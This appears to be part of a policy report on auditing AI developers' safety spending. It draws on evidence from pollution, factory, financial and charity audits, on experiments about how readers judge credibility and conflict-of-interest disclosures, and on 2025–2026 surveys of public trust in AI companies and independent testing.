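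Safety spending is also harder to recheck than pollution. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but a second auditor of last year's spending would have to use the same logs as the first, and the company might have altered them. The closest equivalent would be surprise visits during the year, when an engineer could list every job running on a cluster at a random moment. The auditor could later check whether the annual figures described those jobs in the same way.

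In each year of the experiment, around 30% of the plants filed no report, under both the old and the new rules, even though the law required one. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants chose not to file. In a voluntary scheme, AI companies with unflattering figures could avoid an audit even more easily.

### Factory auditors

A much larger set of audits also suggests that payment matters. Global brands use auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. These audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

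Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company, which asked to remain anonymous, carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with one another so that lasting differences between factories wouldn't distort the results.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agents paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men. Among teams with nobody over 30, the first year of experience was associated with roughly 6% more reported violations, and each later year with a smaller increase.

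The study didn't recheck the audits, so fewer reported violations could mean there were fewer to find. This is less of a worry for the finding about payment, because the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record didn't influence the decision. The evidence is still weaker than it would be from a randomised experiment in which a second team repeats the measurements.

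A returning auditor may look for the same problems again or become friendly with the managers, but an auditor who has never seen an AI company's computing records may need months to understand them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. An audit firm could also keep an AI company as a client while changing the team. Replacing half the team may not be enough, though, because the factory study counted a visit as a repeat if even one member had returned.

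What workers disclose may also depend on who the auditor is. Most of the workers in these factories were women, and auditors told the researchers that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. At an AI company, a safety researcher might be franker about missing compute with another engineer than with an accountant. In a second study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more after an audit when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring programme also took a cooperative approach.

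### Why accounting firms may resist pressure better

Studies of company accounts often find that fees have little effect on auditors' opinions. Many look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive the coming year. Clients want to avoid these warnings because lenders and investors may leave. If higher fees made auditors more lenient, clients that paid more should receive fewer warnings.

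DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence*, found no significant link between these warnings and auditors' fees, whether for audits, for other services such as consulting, or in total. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* covers manufacturers in financial trouble and also reports no link with fees for other services. It did find that clients with higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning, perhaps because doubtful cases take more work.

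The results are mixed. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors were less likely to warn about a distressed client when the client paid them more for other services. Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse audits, because auditors sometimes warn about companies that survive.

The threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation probably explains much of the difference from Gujarat. DeFond and colleagues argue that auditors have more to lose in these ways than to gain by pleasing one client. When a company goes bankrupt, everyone can see whether its auditor gave a warning, and investors who lost money may sue. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading ran little risk, because the regulator barely examined the reports, and a reputation for leniency could even attract customers.

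But the fee studies only compared clients that paid their auditors more with clients that paid less. Companies normally hire and pay their own auditors, and if depending on clients for income makes every auditor a little lenient, this comparison wouldn't reveal it. The studies also look at whether auditors issue warnings, so they could miss an auditor who avoids finding problems.

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Rating agencies have reputations to protect, so concern for reputation doesn't seem to fully remove the problem.

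An auditor of safety spending would be somewhere between these cases. A large accounting firm would have a reputation to protect, but an exaggerated figure for the share spent on safety may never be discovered, whereas a bankruptcy is. I think the auditor's position would be close to that of the auditors in Gujarat unless it is legally liable to readers or someone rechecks its work.

### Inspecting the auditors

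In the early 2000s, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB offers a chance to see what inspecting auditors can achieve under that arrangement.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether investors took audited earnings more seriously once public oversight of auditors began. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the inspection schedule, so the researchers could largely separate its effect from other changes in the market.

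Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly investors reacted to earnings news. When a company announces profits 10% higher than investors expected, for example, its shares might rise by 5% if investors trust the figure but by only 3% if they suspect the company inflated it. They found that after oversight began, reactions to earnings news became stronger and investors traded more when companies filed their annual reports.

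This is evidence about credibility, since investors reacted as if they believed the figures more. It doesn't directly show that the figures became more accurate, although investors have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they trust bad figures. Most people have no such reason to follow audit inspections, and many have probably never heard of the PCAOB. An inspector might therefore make an AI audit more trustworthy without making it much better known to the public.

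Gujarat's rechecks repeated the original measurement, but this kind of inspection doesn't have to. The inspector can read the auditor's files to see which computing jobs it tested, what evidence it accepted and which errors it let pass. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, an inspector could review every audit instead of a sample. The inspector might still miss forged logs that the auditor had accepted as real.

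### Certified green bonds

A green bond, like a safety pledge, involves a promise about spending. The company borrows money and promises to spend it on climate-friendly projects. It can pay an outside organisation to certify the bond.

Flammer (2021), in *Corporate Green Bonds*, used an event study to compare the change in companies' share prices when they announced green bonds with the change expected from the rest of the market. The average extra gain was 0.49%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $49 million, close to the $50 million that the earlier example assumed an audited company would gain from being believed.

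The share-price gain was larger for certified bonds and for companies issuing their first green bond. *Green Bonds* (Flammer, 2020), a companion paper, put the average gain at 0.67% over two days. About two-thirds of the bonds had independent certification. Issuers' environmental performance also improved afterwards, but both the improvement and the share-price gain were statistically significant only for certified bonds. The uncertified group was smaller, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect in it.

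Certification may have convinced investors, but companies with serious plans may also have been more likely to seek it. The certificate would then be a sign of quality the company already had, like education in Spence's model. If a government required every AI developer to get the same certificate, having one would no longer distinguish the careful companies, and its value would depend entirely on how well the certifier did its job.

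Investors seem to respond to a check that the company arranged itself, which is encouraging for the AI companies that commission the first audits. But shareholders mainly care about what a green bond does for the value of their shares, while the public would want to know whether the safety work happened. Certifiers also often assess a green bond before the company spends the money. A similar certificate for an AI company could confirm that its definition of safety was reasonable, but someone would still have to check how the company spent the money.

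### Charities and their expense ratios

Charities provide the closest measured parallel to the share of spending that an AI company devotes to safety. American charities have to report how much they spend on programmes (the work the charity exists to do), administration and fundraising on a public tax return called Form 990. Donors tend to prefer charities that spend a high share on programmes.

Suppose a charity spends $7 million on programmes, $1 million on administration and $2 million on fundraising. Its programme share is 70%. If it relabels $1.5 million of fundraising letters as public education, the share rises to 85%, even though the letters haven't changed. An AI company that relabels product work as safety raises its reported safety spending in much the same way.

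Many charities have reported no fundraising costs at all. Michelle Yetman, an accounting professor, told Poets&Quants' *Thought Leadership at UC Davis Graduate School of Management* (2024) that her research began with a report that half of nonprofits did so. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* puts the share at 37% among nonprofits that received at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000, and at over 18% among those that raised $5 million or more. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a news agency's count of 15,389 nonprofits that reported zero fundraising costs, or 41% of those with annual budgets of at least $1 million.

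Some of these zeros may be accurate, for example when a related organisation raises the money. But Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, found charities that reported no fundraising costs despite online evidence of activities that looked like fundraising, and concluded that at least some of the zeros came from improper reporting. Charities were more likely to report zero when their donations or their managers' pay depended more on the programme share. An AI company that tied executives' bonuses to its safety share would give them the same incentive to misreport.

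Other errors may come from confusion. *Misreporting Fundraising* compares charities' tax returns with separate reports that state governments collect on their telemarketing campaigns. Suppose a telemarketer raises $1 million and keeps $700,000 as its fee. The charity should report $1 million of donations and $700,000 of costs, but some report only the remaining $300,000. Charities that were smaller, had less accounting expertise or faced less monitoring were more likely to make this mistake. The state reports exposed the errors, much as a cloud provider's bills could expose compute missing from an AI company's records.

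Charities have also fought accounting rules on joint costs. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, the rules made them count part of the cost of some newsletters as fundraising. The newsletters combined educational material with requests for money, and many charities wanted to count the whole cost as programme spending. An AI company would have a similar reason to count all of its joint post-training as safety spending.

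Ordinary audits haven't stopped charities from misreporting their fundraising costs. Some charities' audited accounts showed large fundraising costs, while their tax returns, which the public was more likely to see, showed none. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes one such charity, whose audited accounts showed more than $500,000 of fundraising expenses. Almost a year later, nobody there had noticed the error in its tax return, and nobody could explain it. In other cases the audited accounts themselves were wrong. One organisation reported no fundraising costs even though it had a part-time employee who worked only on fundraising.

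This may be partly because moving a cost from one category to another leaves total spending unchanged, so an auditor checking the accounts as a whole has less reason to worry about it. But a safety share depends on how costs are categorised, so an AI company's ordinary audited accounts would offer little protection against relabelling, even if the total were accurate.

The charity evidence doesn't show how much AI companies would exaggerate their safety spending. Charities are mostly much smaller, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't easily blame misreporting on a lack of accounting skill. But charities report their spending in standard categories on a public form, and AI companies have neither.

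### Who could choose and pay an AI company's auditor

Under the company-pays model, the company also chooses its auditor, but these two decisions could be separate. In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. According to J-PAL, plants still have to pay for their audits, but software chooses the auditor. An AI company could likewise pay a fixed fee to an independent body, which would appoint an auditor the company couldn't dismiss.

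Assigning auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did, would be harder with AI companies. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, while only a few firms may be able to audit a large computing cluster. Some of those may already work for the company or a competitor. The appointing body would have to exclude firms with conflicts, and perhaps let the company object to an auditor if the company published its reasons. The company would also have to show valuable secrets to a firm it hadn't chosen, so it might resist unless the law required it to take part.

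The report's users could also pay, as brands do for many factory audits. This works when a few large buyers need the information. It would be difficult with the public, because anyone could read a published report without paying. Insurers or large customers might pay, but they could keep the results to themselves. A government could fund the audits with a levy on AI companies, though officials who want a domestic AI industry to succeed might not welcome bad news either.

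Smaller changes would still let the company choose its auditor. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that made their clients pay upfront, so that an agency couldn't lose its fee by giving a poor rating, though it could still lose the next job. Rotating auditors regularly would limit how much future business depends on one client, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing the false reports.

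Rechecks by someone else matter more if an AI company insists on choosing its own auditor, but they may also be the hardest reform to maintain. Gujarat's regulator approved all three main reforms in 2012, but by 2019 its officials were still reading audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

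## Experiments on readers: which features of a report raise belief

Random assignment and rechecks can make an audit more accurate, but most people who read the result won't know about either. They will see a percentage, the name of a firm and a few lines of explanation. Researchers have tested how such details affect belief by giving people the same claim with different supporting information. Because the claim is equally true in every version, these experiments measure how much people believe a report but can't show how much belief it deserves.

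### A trusted name

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four controversial subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same text credited to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

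Right after the reading, a net 23% of opinions had moved towards the article's view when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted, after subtracting those that moved the other way. Distrust made the students less likely to accept the article's view, even though they learned the facts about equally well in both cases.

The effect varied by topic. Oppenheimer moved a net 36% of opinions on submarines and Pravda moved none, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. These comparisons rest on only 25 to 36 readings each, so some of the variation may be chance.

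The students' earlier opinions mattered about as much as the source. They thought the facts justified an article's conclusion 72% of the time when they already agreed with it and trusted the source, about 50% when only one of these was true, and 37% when neither was. Many people already have a view of AI companies, and a respected auditor may only offset the effect of that view.

The trusted sources probably seemed both better informed and more honest than the distrusted ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of honesty. An AI company may have to choose between the two qualities when it picks an auditor. The experiment also had no version without a named source, so Hovland and Weiss couldn't tell whether a trusted name raises belief or a distrusted one lowers it.

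Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The net change in opinion was about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with the source. A company that announces an unaudited safety-spending figure might therefore persuade as many people after a month as one that paid for an audit. Hovland and Weiss expected a reminder of the source to remove the effect, which is a reason to print the auditor's name beside the figure every time the company repeats it.

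Readers may also rely on an auditor's name to avoid the harder work of evaluating the audit. Chaiken (1980) studied the simple rules people use when they don't weigh a message's arguments in detail. Few members of the public will want to think about how to divide the cost of joint post-training. It is much easier to assume that big accounting firms know what they're doing, but readers who assume this will give a famous firm's careless audit as much credit as a careful one.

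### Saying what the speaker would rather not say

A statement can also persuade because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. In 1978 Eagly, Wood and Chaiken gave students a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The students found it more persuasive and less biased when they thought the speaker was a politician with a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. A pro-business politician had a reason to keep quiet, so the speech was more likely to be based on the facts than one by an environmentalist to other environmentalists, who might have said the same thing regardless.

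An auditor who criticises a paying client is in a similar position. Some evidence from medicine suggests that readers find bad news more believable, though perhaps for different reasons. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented drug trial. In one version the new drug worked better than an established one and had few side effects, while in another it worked no better and had serious side effects. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated the bad result 5.1 out of 10 for credibility and the good result 4.3, even though the trial had the same weaknesses in both versions.

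Half of the summaries also disclosed that a drug company had paid for the trial. The bad result gained no more credibility in those summaries than in the others. It should have if the psychiatrists had been thinking about the sponsor's motives, since a bad result goes against the sponsor's interests. They may just have known that medical journals publish too many good results, and been suspicious of another one.

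An audit report that lists some errors in the company's figures will probably be more convincing than one that lists none. In the earlier specimen, the auditor found that six of 60 smaller projects weren't safety work, and reporting this might make readers trust the 7.7% more. That extra trust is justified when the errors are genuine, because they show that the auditor looked. But a company could gain the same trust without making its figure more accurate, by leaving a few harmless mistakes for the auditor to find or accepting criticism on points nobody cares about.

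### Does assurance help, and who should give it?

Sustainability reports are a fairly close comparison for reports on safety spending, because companies choose much of what they report and some pay for outside assurance. In *Assurance of sustainability reports*, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) used an experimental questionnaire to vary whether a report had assurance, the level of assurance (reasonable or limited), and who provided it (a top-tier accounting firm or a specialist consultant). Readers thought the environmental and social information was more reliable when it had assurance.

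Neither the level of assurance nor the type of assurer had a significant effect on its own, but the combination did. Readers had more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a top-tier accounting firm than from a consultant. With limited assurance, the type of assurer made no difference.

*Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation* (Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett, 2011) describes a similar experiment with financial analysts in Australia, Britain and the United States. Assurance made a company's social responsibility report more credible in all three countries. American analysts found the report more credible when the assurer was an accountant rather than a sustainability consultant, while Australian and British analysts saw little difference. The report was also more credible when assurance was common in the company's industry. Audits of safety spending are not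 customary among AI developers, so the first company to commission one may gain less credibility from it than later ones.

Unlike most of the public, the analysts read company reports for a living. If American analysts prefer accountants, other Americans might too, but the analysts may have been thinking partly of the accountants' training and legal duties, which a less expert reader wouldn't know about.

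The weak response to the level of assurance is more worrying, though a single experiment without a significant difference doesn't prove that readers treat limited and reasonable assurance alike. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a clean opinion from the strict auditor should raise belief from 30% to about 80%. Suppose that auditor gave reasonable assurance, which lets through a tenth of false claims, and that limited assurance lets through half. A limited assurance report should then raise belief only to 45%. A reader who went to 80% after either report would be 35 points too confident in the cheaper one. If readers did this, the company would have little reason to pay for reasonable assurance.

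### When readers learn who paid

Drug trials raise the same problem as the company-pays model, because drug companies fund many trials of their own products. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether American doctors take this into account. According to *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post about the study on the blog The Incidental Economist, 269 doctors each read three summaries of invented trials. One named a large drug company as the funder, one named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one named no funder. The trials also differed in how rigorous their methods were.

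The doctors noticed the differences in rigour and trusted the better trials more. But at every level of rigour, they had less confidence in trials funded by a drug company and were less willing to prescribe the drug. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reported that they had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH.

According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the researchers were concerned that the doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials. They thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. The Incidental Economist is more sympathetic to the doctors. A summary doesn't show whether the sponsor withheld data, buried earlier trials that failed, or hired a ghostwriter, so it can be rational to trust a sponsored trial less than its methods seem to deserve, though nobody knows how much less. Readers of a safety audit have the same difficulty,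 because they can't see which auditors the company turned down or which questions it persuaded the auditor not to ask.

Two later experiments didn't find this discount. In the Dutch study, by Tijdink and colleagues, disclosing the drug company's money changed psychiatrists' credibility ratings by only 0.12 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. The same psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply that belief to the summary they were rating.

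Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real trials, all funded by drug companies and favourable to the drug. They gave each of 354 French family doctors one summary, which named the funder, named both the funder and the authors' financial ties, or mentioned neither. Average confidence differed by at most 0.6 points out of 10 between the three groups, and no difference was statistically significant. The study had enough doctors to detect a large effect but could have missed a modest one.

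Differences in the experiments' design may explain part of the disagreement. Kesselheim's doctors each read three summaries with different funding, so they could compare a study funded by a drug company with one funded by the NIH. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and may have paid little attention to the funding line at the bottom. If so, a person who reads a single company's safety audit might not react to the company having paid for it, while a journalist comparing five audits, one of them paid for by a public body, probably would react to who paid.

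If readers discount company-paid audits regardless of quality, they will trust a strict audit less than it deserves when the company pays for it. That is an argument for an independent payer, in addition to the evidence from Gujarat. But readers might also trust an audit more because a public body paid for it, even if the auditor did the same work.

### Disclosing a conflict can backfire

The specimen report tells readers that the company chose and paid the auditor, which should let them allow for any bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this kind of disclosure can leave people worse off. They had 147 students play a game about the value of six jars of coins. An adviser examined each jar closely and suggested a value to a guesser, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate.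 So did one group of advisers, and the guessers knew this. Other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of their guessers saw a note in large type saying so.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results from Cain's dissertation of the same title.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no note | Adviser gains from high guesses, with note |
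|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The note may have made guessers more cautious. Their estimates were about $2.50 further from the advice with it, although that difference could be chance. But the advice went up by $4, and the guessers' errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice, and that the note made advisers feel freer to mislead people. The researchers examined both explanations again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

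The game was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. In a follow-up with 261 people, advisers suggested prices for local houses, kept the same partner for four rounds, and had to write out any disclosure by hand. Advisers with no reason to exaggerate suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 if they didn't have to disclose this incentive and $255,000 if they did. Guessers discounted the advice more clearly than in the jar game, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on what the two sides earned.

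Disclosure can even make an adviser seem more trustworthy. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings became more credible, at least for a while. He suggests that a patient might admire a doctor for being open about her funding, and so follow her advice more closely. An auditor's frank statement of its fee could have the same effect on some readers.

Unlike the students in these games, auditors have professional standards to follow and can lose their licence. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure does less harm in some experiments that include feedback, sanctions or norms. But they argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An auditor who has worked with a company for years may favour it without noticing,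 and readers would find this bias much harder to correct for.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin game in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion doesn't apply well to audits, because the auditor's client is the company, not the reader.

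These findings don't justify removing the line about the fee. Removing it might raise belief, but only because readers wouldn't know about the fee. The experiments do show that disclosing the fee is a poor substitute for changing who pays the auditor.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit promises and what it does promise. A reader who sees "in our opinion, the figures are fairly stated" may think the auditor checked every computing job, or that the company is honest in general. The most dangerous misreading of a safety spending audit would be that the company's models are safe. The specimen report's disclaimer about this is in its last row, where a hurried reader might miss it.

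Auditors could close the gap between what readers expect of them and what they do by doing more, or by explaining their work better. Explaining costs less but may not work. In 2012 Gold, Gronewold and Pott compared auditors in Germany with financial analysts and students. Some participants saw a full audit report that explained what auditors and managers are each responsible for, and others saw only the opinion. The analysts and students expected more of auditors than the auditors did, and the explanations didn't narrow that difference.

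Plain warnings can also fail to reduce the influence of a biased suggestion. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group was told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, another that it came from someone trying to push them down, and a third that it was random. Accuracy improved the students' chances of winning $100, but the suggestions still strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

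A line saying "we did not assess whether this spending made any model safer" is easier for readers to take into account, because they only have to remember what the auditor didn't do. It could still fail if the large "7.7% on safety" above it has already reassured them.

Details about how an audit was done seem more useful to experts than to the public. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could tell strong trials from weak ones when the summary described the methods, and an engineer or a specialist journalist might be able to judge an audit in the same way from a description of the auditor's tests. The public could then benefit indirectly if an expert reads the full report and objects to it.

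Researchers could test a draft of the public page before publication. They might write one version about a thorough audit and another about a weak one, then show each to several hundred people, with and without a famous firm's logo. If the logo raised belief by 15 points in both versions, it would be leading readers to trust the weak audit more than they should. Researchers could also ask readers whether the auditor had checked that the models were safe, and rewrite the page until most people correctly answered no.

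The table rates the evidence for each feature. The ratings apply to the students, doctors and analysts who took part, and would be lower for the general public. None of the experiments used a report about an AI company.

| Feature of the report | Effect on belief | Strength of the evidence | Does it make the report more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any assurance at all | Raises it | Moderate; two experiments agree | Only if the auditor tests the figure properly |
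| Trusted name | Raises it, but the effect can fade within weeks | Fairly strong for trusted against distrusted sources; mixed for accountants against consultants | **Not by itself** |
| Reasonable instead of limited assurance | Little clear effect alone; a top-tier accounting firm gains more from it than a consultant | Weak; one experiment | Usually, because the auditor does more work |
| Company named as funder | Lowers it, or has no clear effect | Mixed; one of three experiments with doctors found a discount | **No**; a independent payer could raise belief even if the work stayed the same |
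| Statement of a conflict of interest | Lowers it too little, and may sometimes raise it | Moderate, but from laboratory games | **No**; advice became more biased |
| Adverse findings | Raise it | Moderate; experiments on a speech and a drug trial agree | Yes if the errors matter; **no** if the company chose harmless ones |
| Description of tests and methods | Raises experts' belief in strong work and lowers it in weak work | Moderate for doctors; weak for the public | Not by itself, but experts can spot a poor audit |
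| Explanation of scope | Little sign that it corrects inflated expectations | Weak; one direct test and one experiment on warnings | **No** |

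## Surveys: whom the public trusts to check AI companies

Participants in those experiments were not asked whom they would want to check an AI company. Pollsters have come closer to that question by asking the general public, mostly in the United States, about testing AI models, regulating the companies and trusting institutions. No pollster seems to have asked about AI companies' safety budgets or audits of those budgets. The polls can suggest which kinds of checker people would initially have some trust in, but not whether they would believe a checker's report that a company spent 7.7% of its research budget on safety.

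### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how much they trust the leaders of AI companies. 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

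Much of the distrust predates those incidents. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Quinnipiac's 74% is higher, but Quinnipiac asked about the companies' leaders, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the incidents. Quinnipiac also found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

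People are suspicious of rules that companies write for themselves, too. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public. The rest saw both motives equally or weren't sure. A developer that writes its own definition of safety spending would probably face similar suspicion, even if the definition is good.

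Few people want AI companies to have no role in managing the technology. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 American adults, respondents tended to doubt that the companies would manage it responsibly by themselves, but wanted them to share the job with government.

### Support for independent testing

Independent checking is popular however pollsters describe it. The table compares the Quinnipiac and Verasight results with a Gallup poll (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*) and a survey of Republican voters for ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more regulation of AI.

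| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| ARI | 750 Republican voters, May 2026 | Which approach to oversight they preferred | Independent testing required by law 71%, voluntary testing by companies 17%, no testing standards 12% |
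| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Whether to require third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Whether to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

Gallup's percentages add up to 157, so many people must have chosen more than one tester. The 37% who want each company to run tests may also want independent experts to run them, which would be close to an audit.

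ARI's result needs more caution because of who paid for the survey and how it worded some questions. One item asked whether big technology companies should "not be allowed to police themselves", which makes disagreeing sound slightly foolish. Still, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, also found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

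### Which checker people prefer

The polls are much less informative about who the independent checker should be. Gallup's "independent experts" could be university engineers, a non-profit testing group or a large accounting firm. None of the published results compares those three as checkers of AI companies, and accounting firms don't appear in any of them.

Some polls ask about roles other than checking companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three, and the technology companies developing AI came fourth. This suggests some goodwill towards scientists, but people who want scientists to steer AI research might still prefer accountants to check a budget.

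The largest study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Respondents had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

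Respondents in the KPMG study also said what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight options, at 74%. The other seven, which included monitoring the system's accuracy and making clear who is accountable for mistakes, scored between 82% and 86%. A dedicated independent regulator also came last of five options for who should regulate AI, at 64%, just behind the industry itself at 65%.

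KPMG's member firms sell assurance, so KPMG had no obvious reason to want third-party assurance ranked last. The low ranking may partly reflect the wording, because most people understand opting out of having their data used (86%) but may not know what being "assured by an independent third party" (74%) involves. That 74% is still a large majority, but the ranking is a reason not to assume that an auditor's signature is what the public most wants.

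Verasight surveyed Americans about a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over whether a new model was safe. Asked whom they trusted more to decide, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. If the survey had not offered that last answer and those respondents had split like the rest, it would have shown Americans preferring the government by 68% to 32%.

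### Party, country and familiarity with AI

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about independent review but different ones about government. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) with party results from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Pew's party groups include people who lean towards that party.

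| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| The same, 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| The same, 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| Support for independent review of the most powerful models, 2026 | 91% | 87% |

Between the two Pew surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Distrust of government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, while nationally it rose only from 62% to 67%. If a federal agency audited safety spending, its reports might convince different people each time the presidency changed parties.

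Opinions of companies have also split by party. Overall distrust was 59% in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Democrats might therefore be more suspicious than Republicans of an audit that OpenAI chose and paid for.

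People who distrust the government may trust a company even less. Verasight found that Democrats, too, were more likely to trust the government than Anthropic to judge the disputed model. A checker would also gain little from being close to either party. Few Americans think either one has an advantage in handling AI, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

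Trust in government varies even more between countries. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. In the same study, the median was 53% for trust in the European Union to regulate AI, 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Most people who use American AI models live outside the United States, and an audit backed by the US government might do little to reassure them.

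In the KPMG study, 84% of people in emerging economies had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Confidence in national governments was lower, at 65% and 58%. Much of this confidence was only moderate. In advanced economies, 30% had high confidence in big technology companies and 26% in their government.

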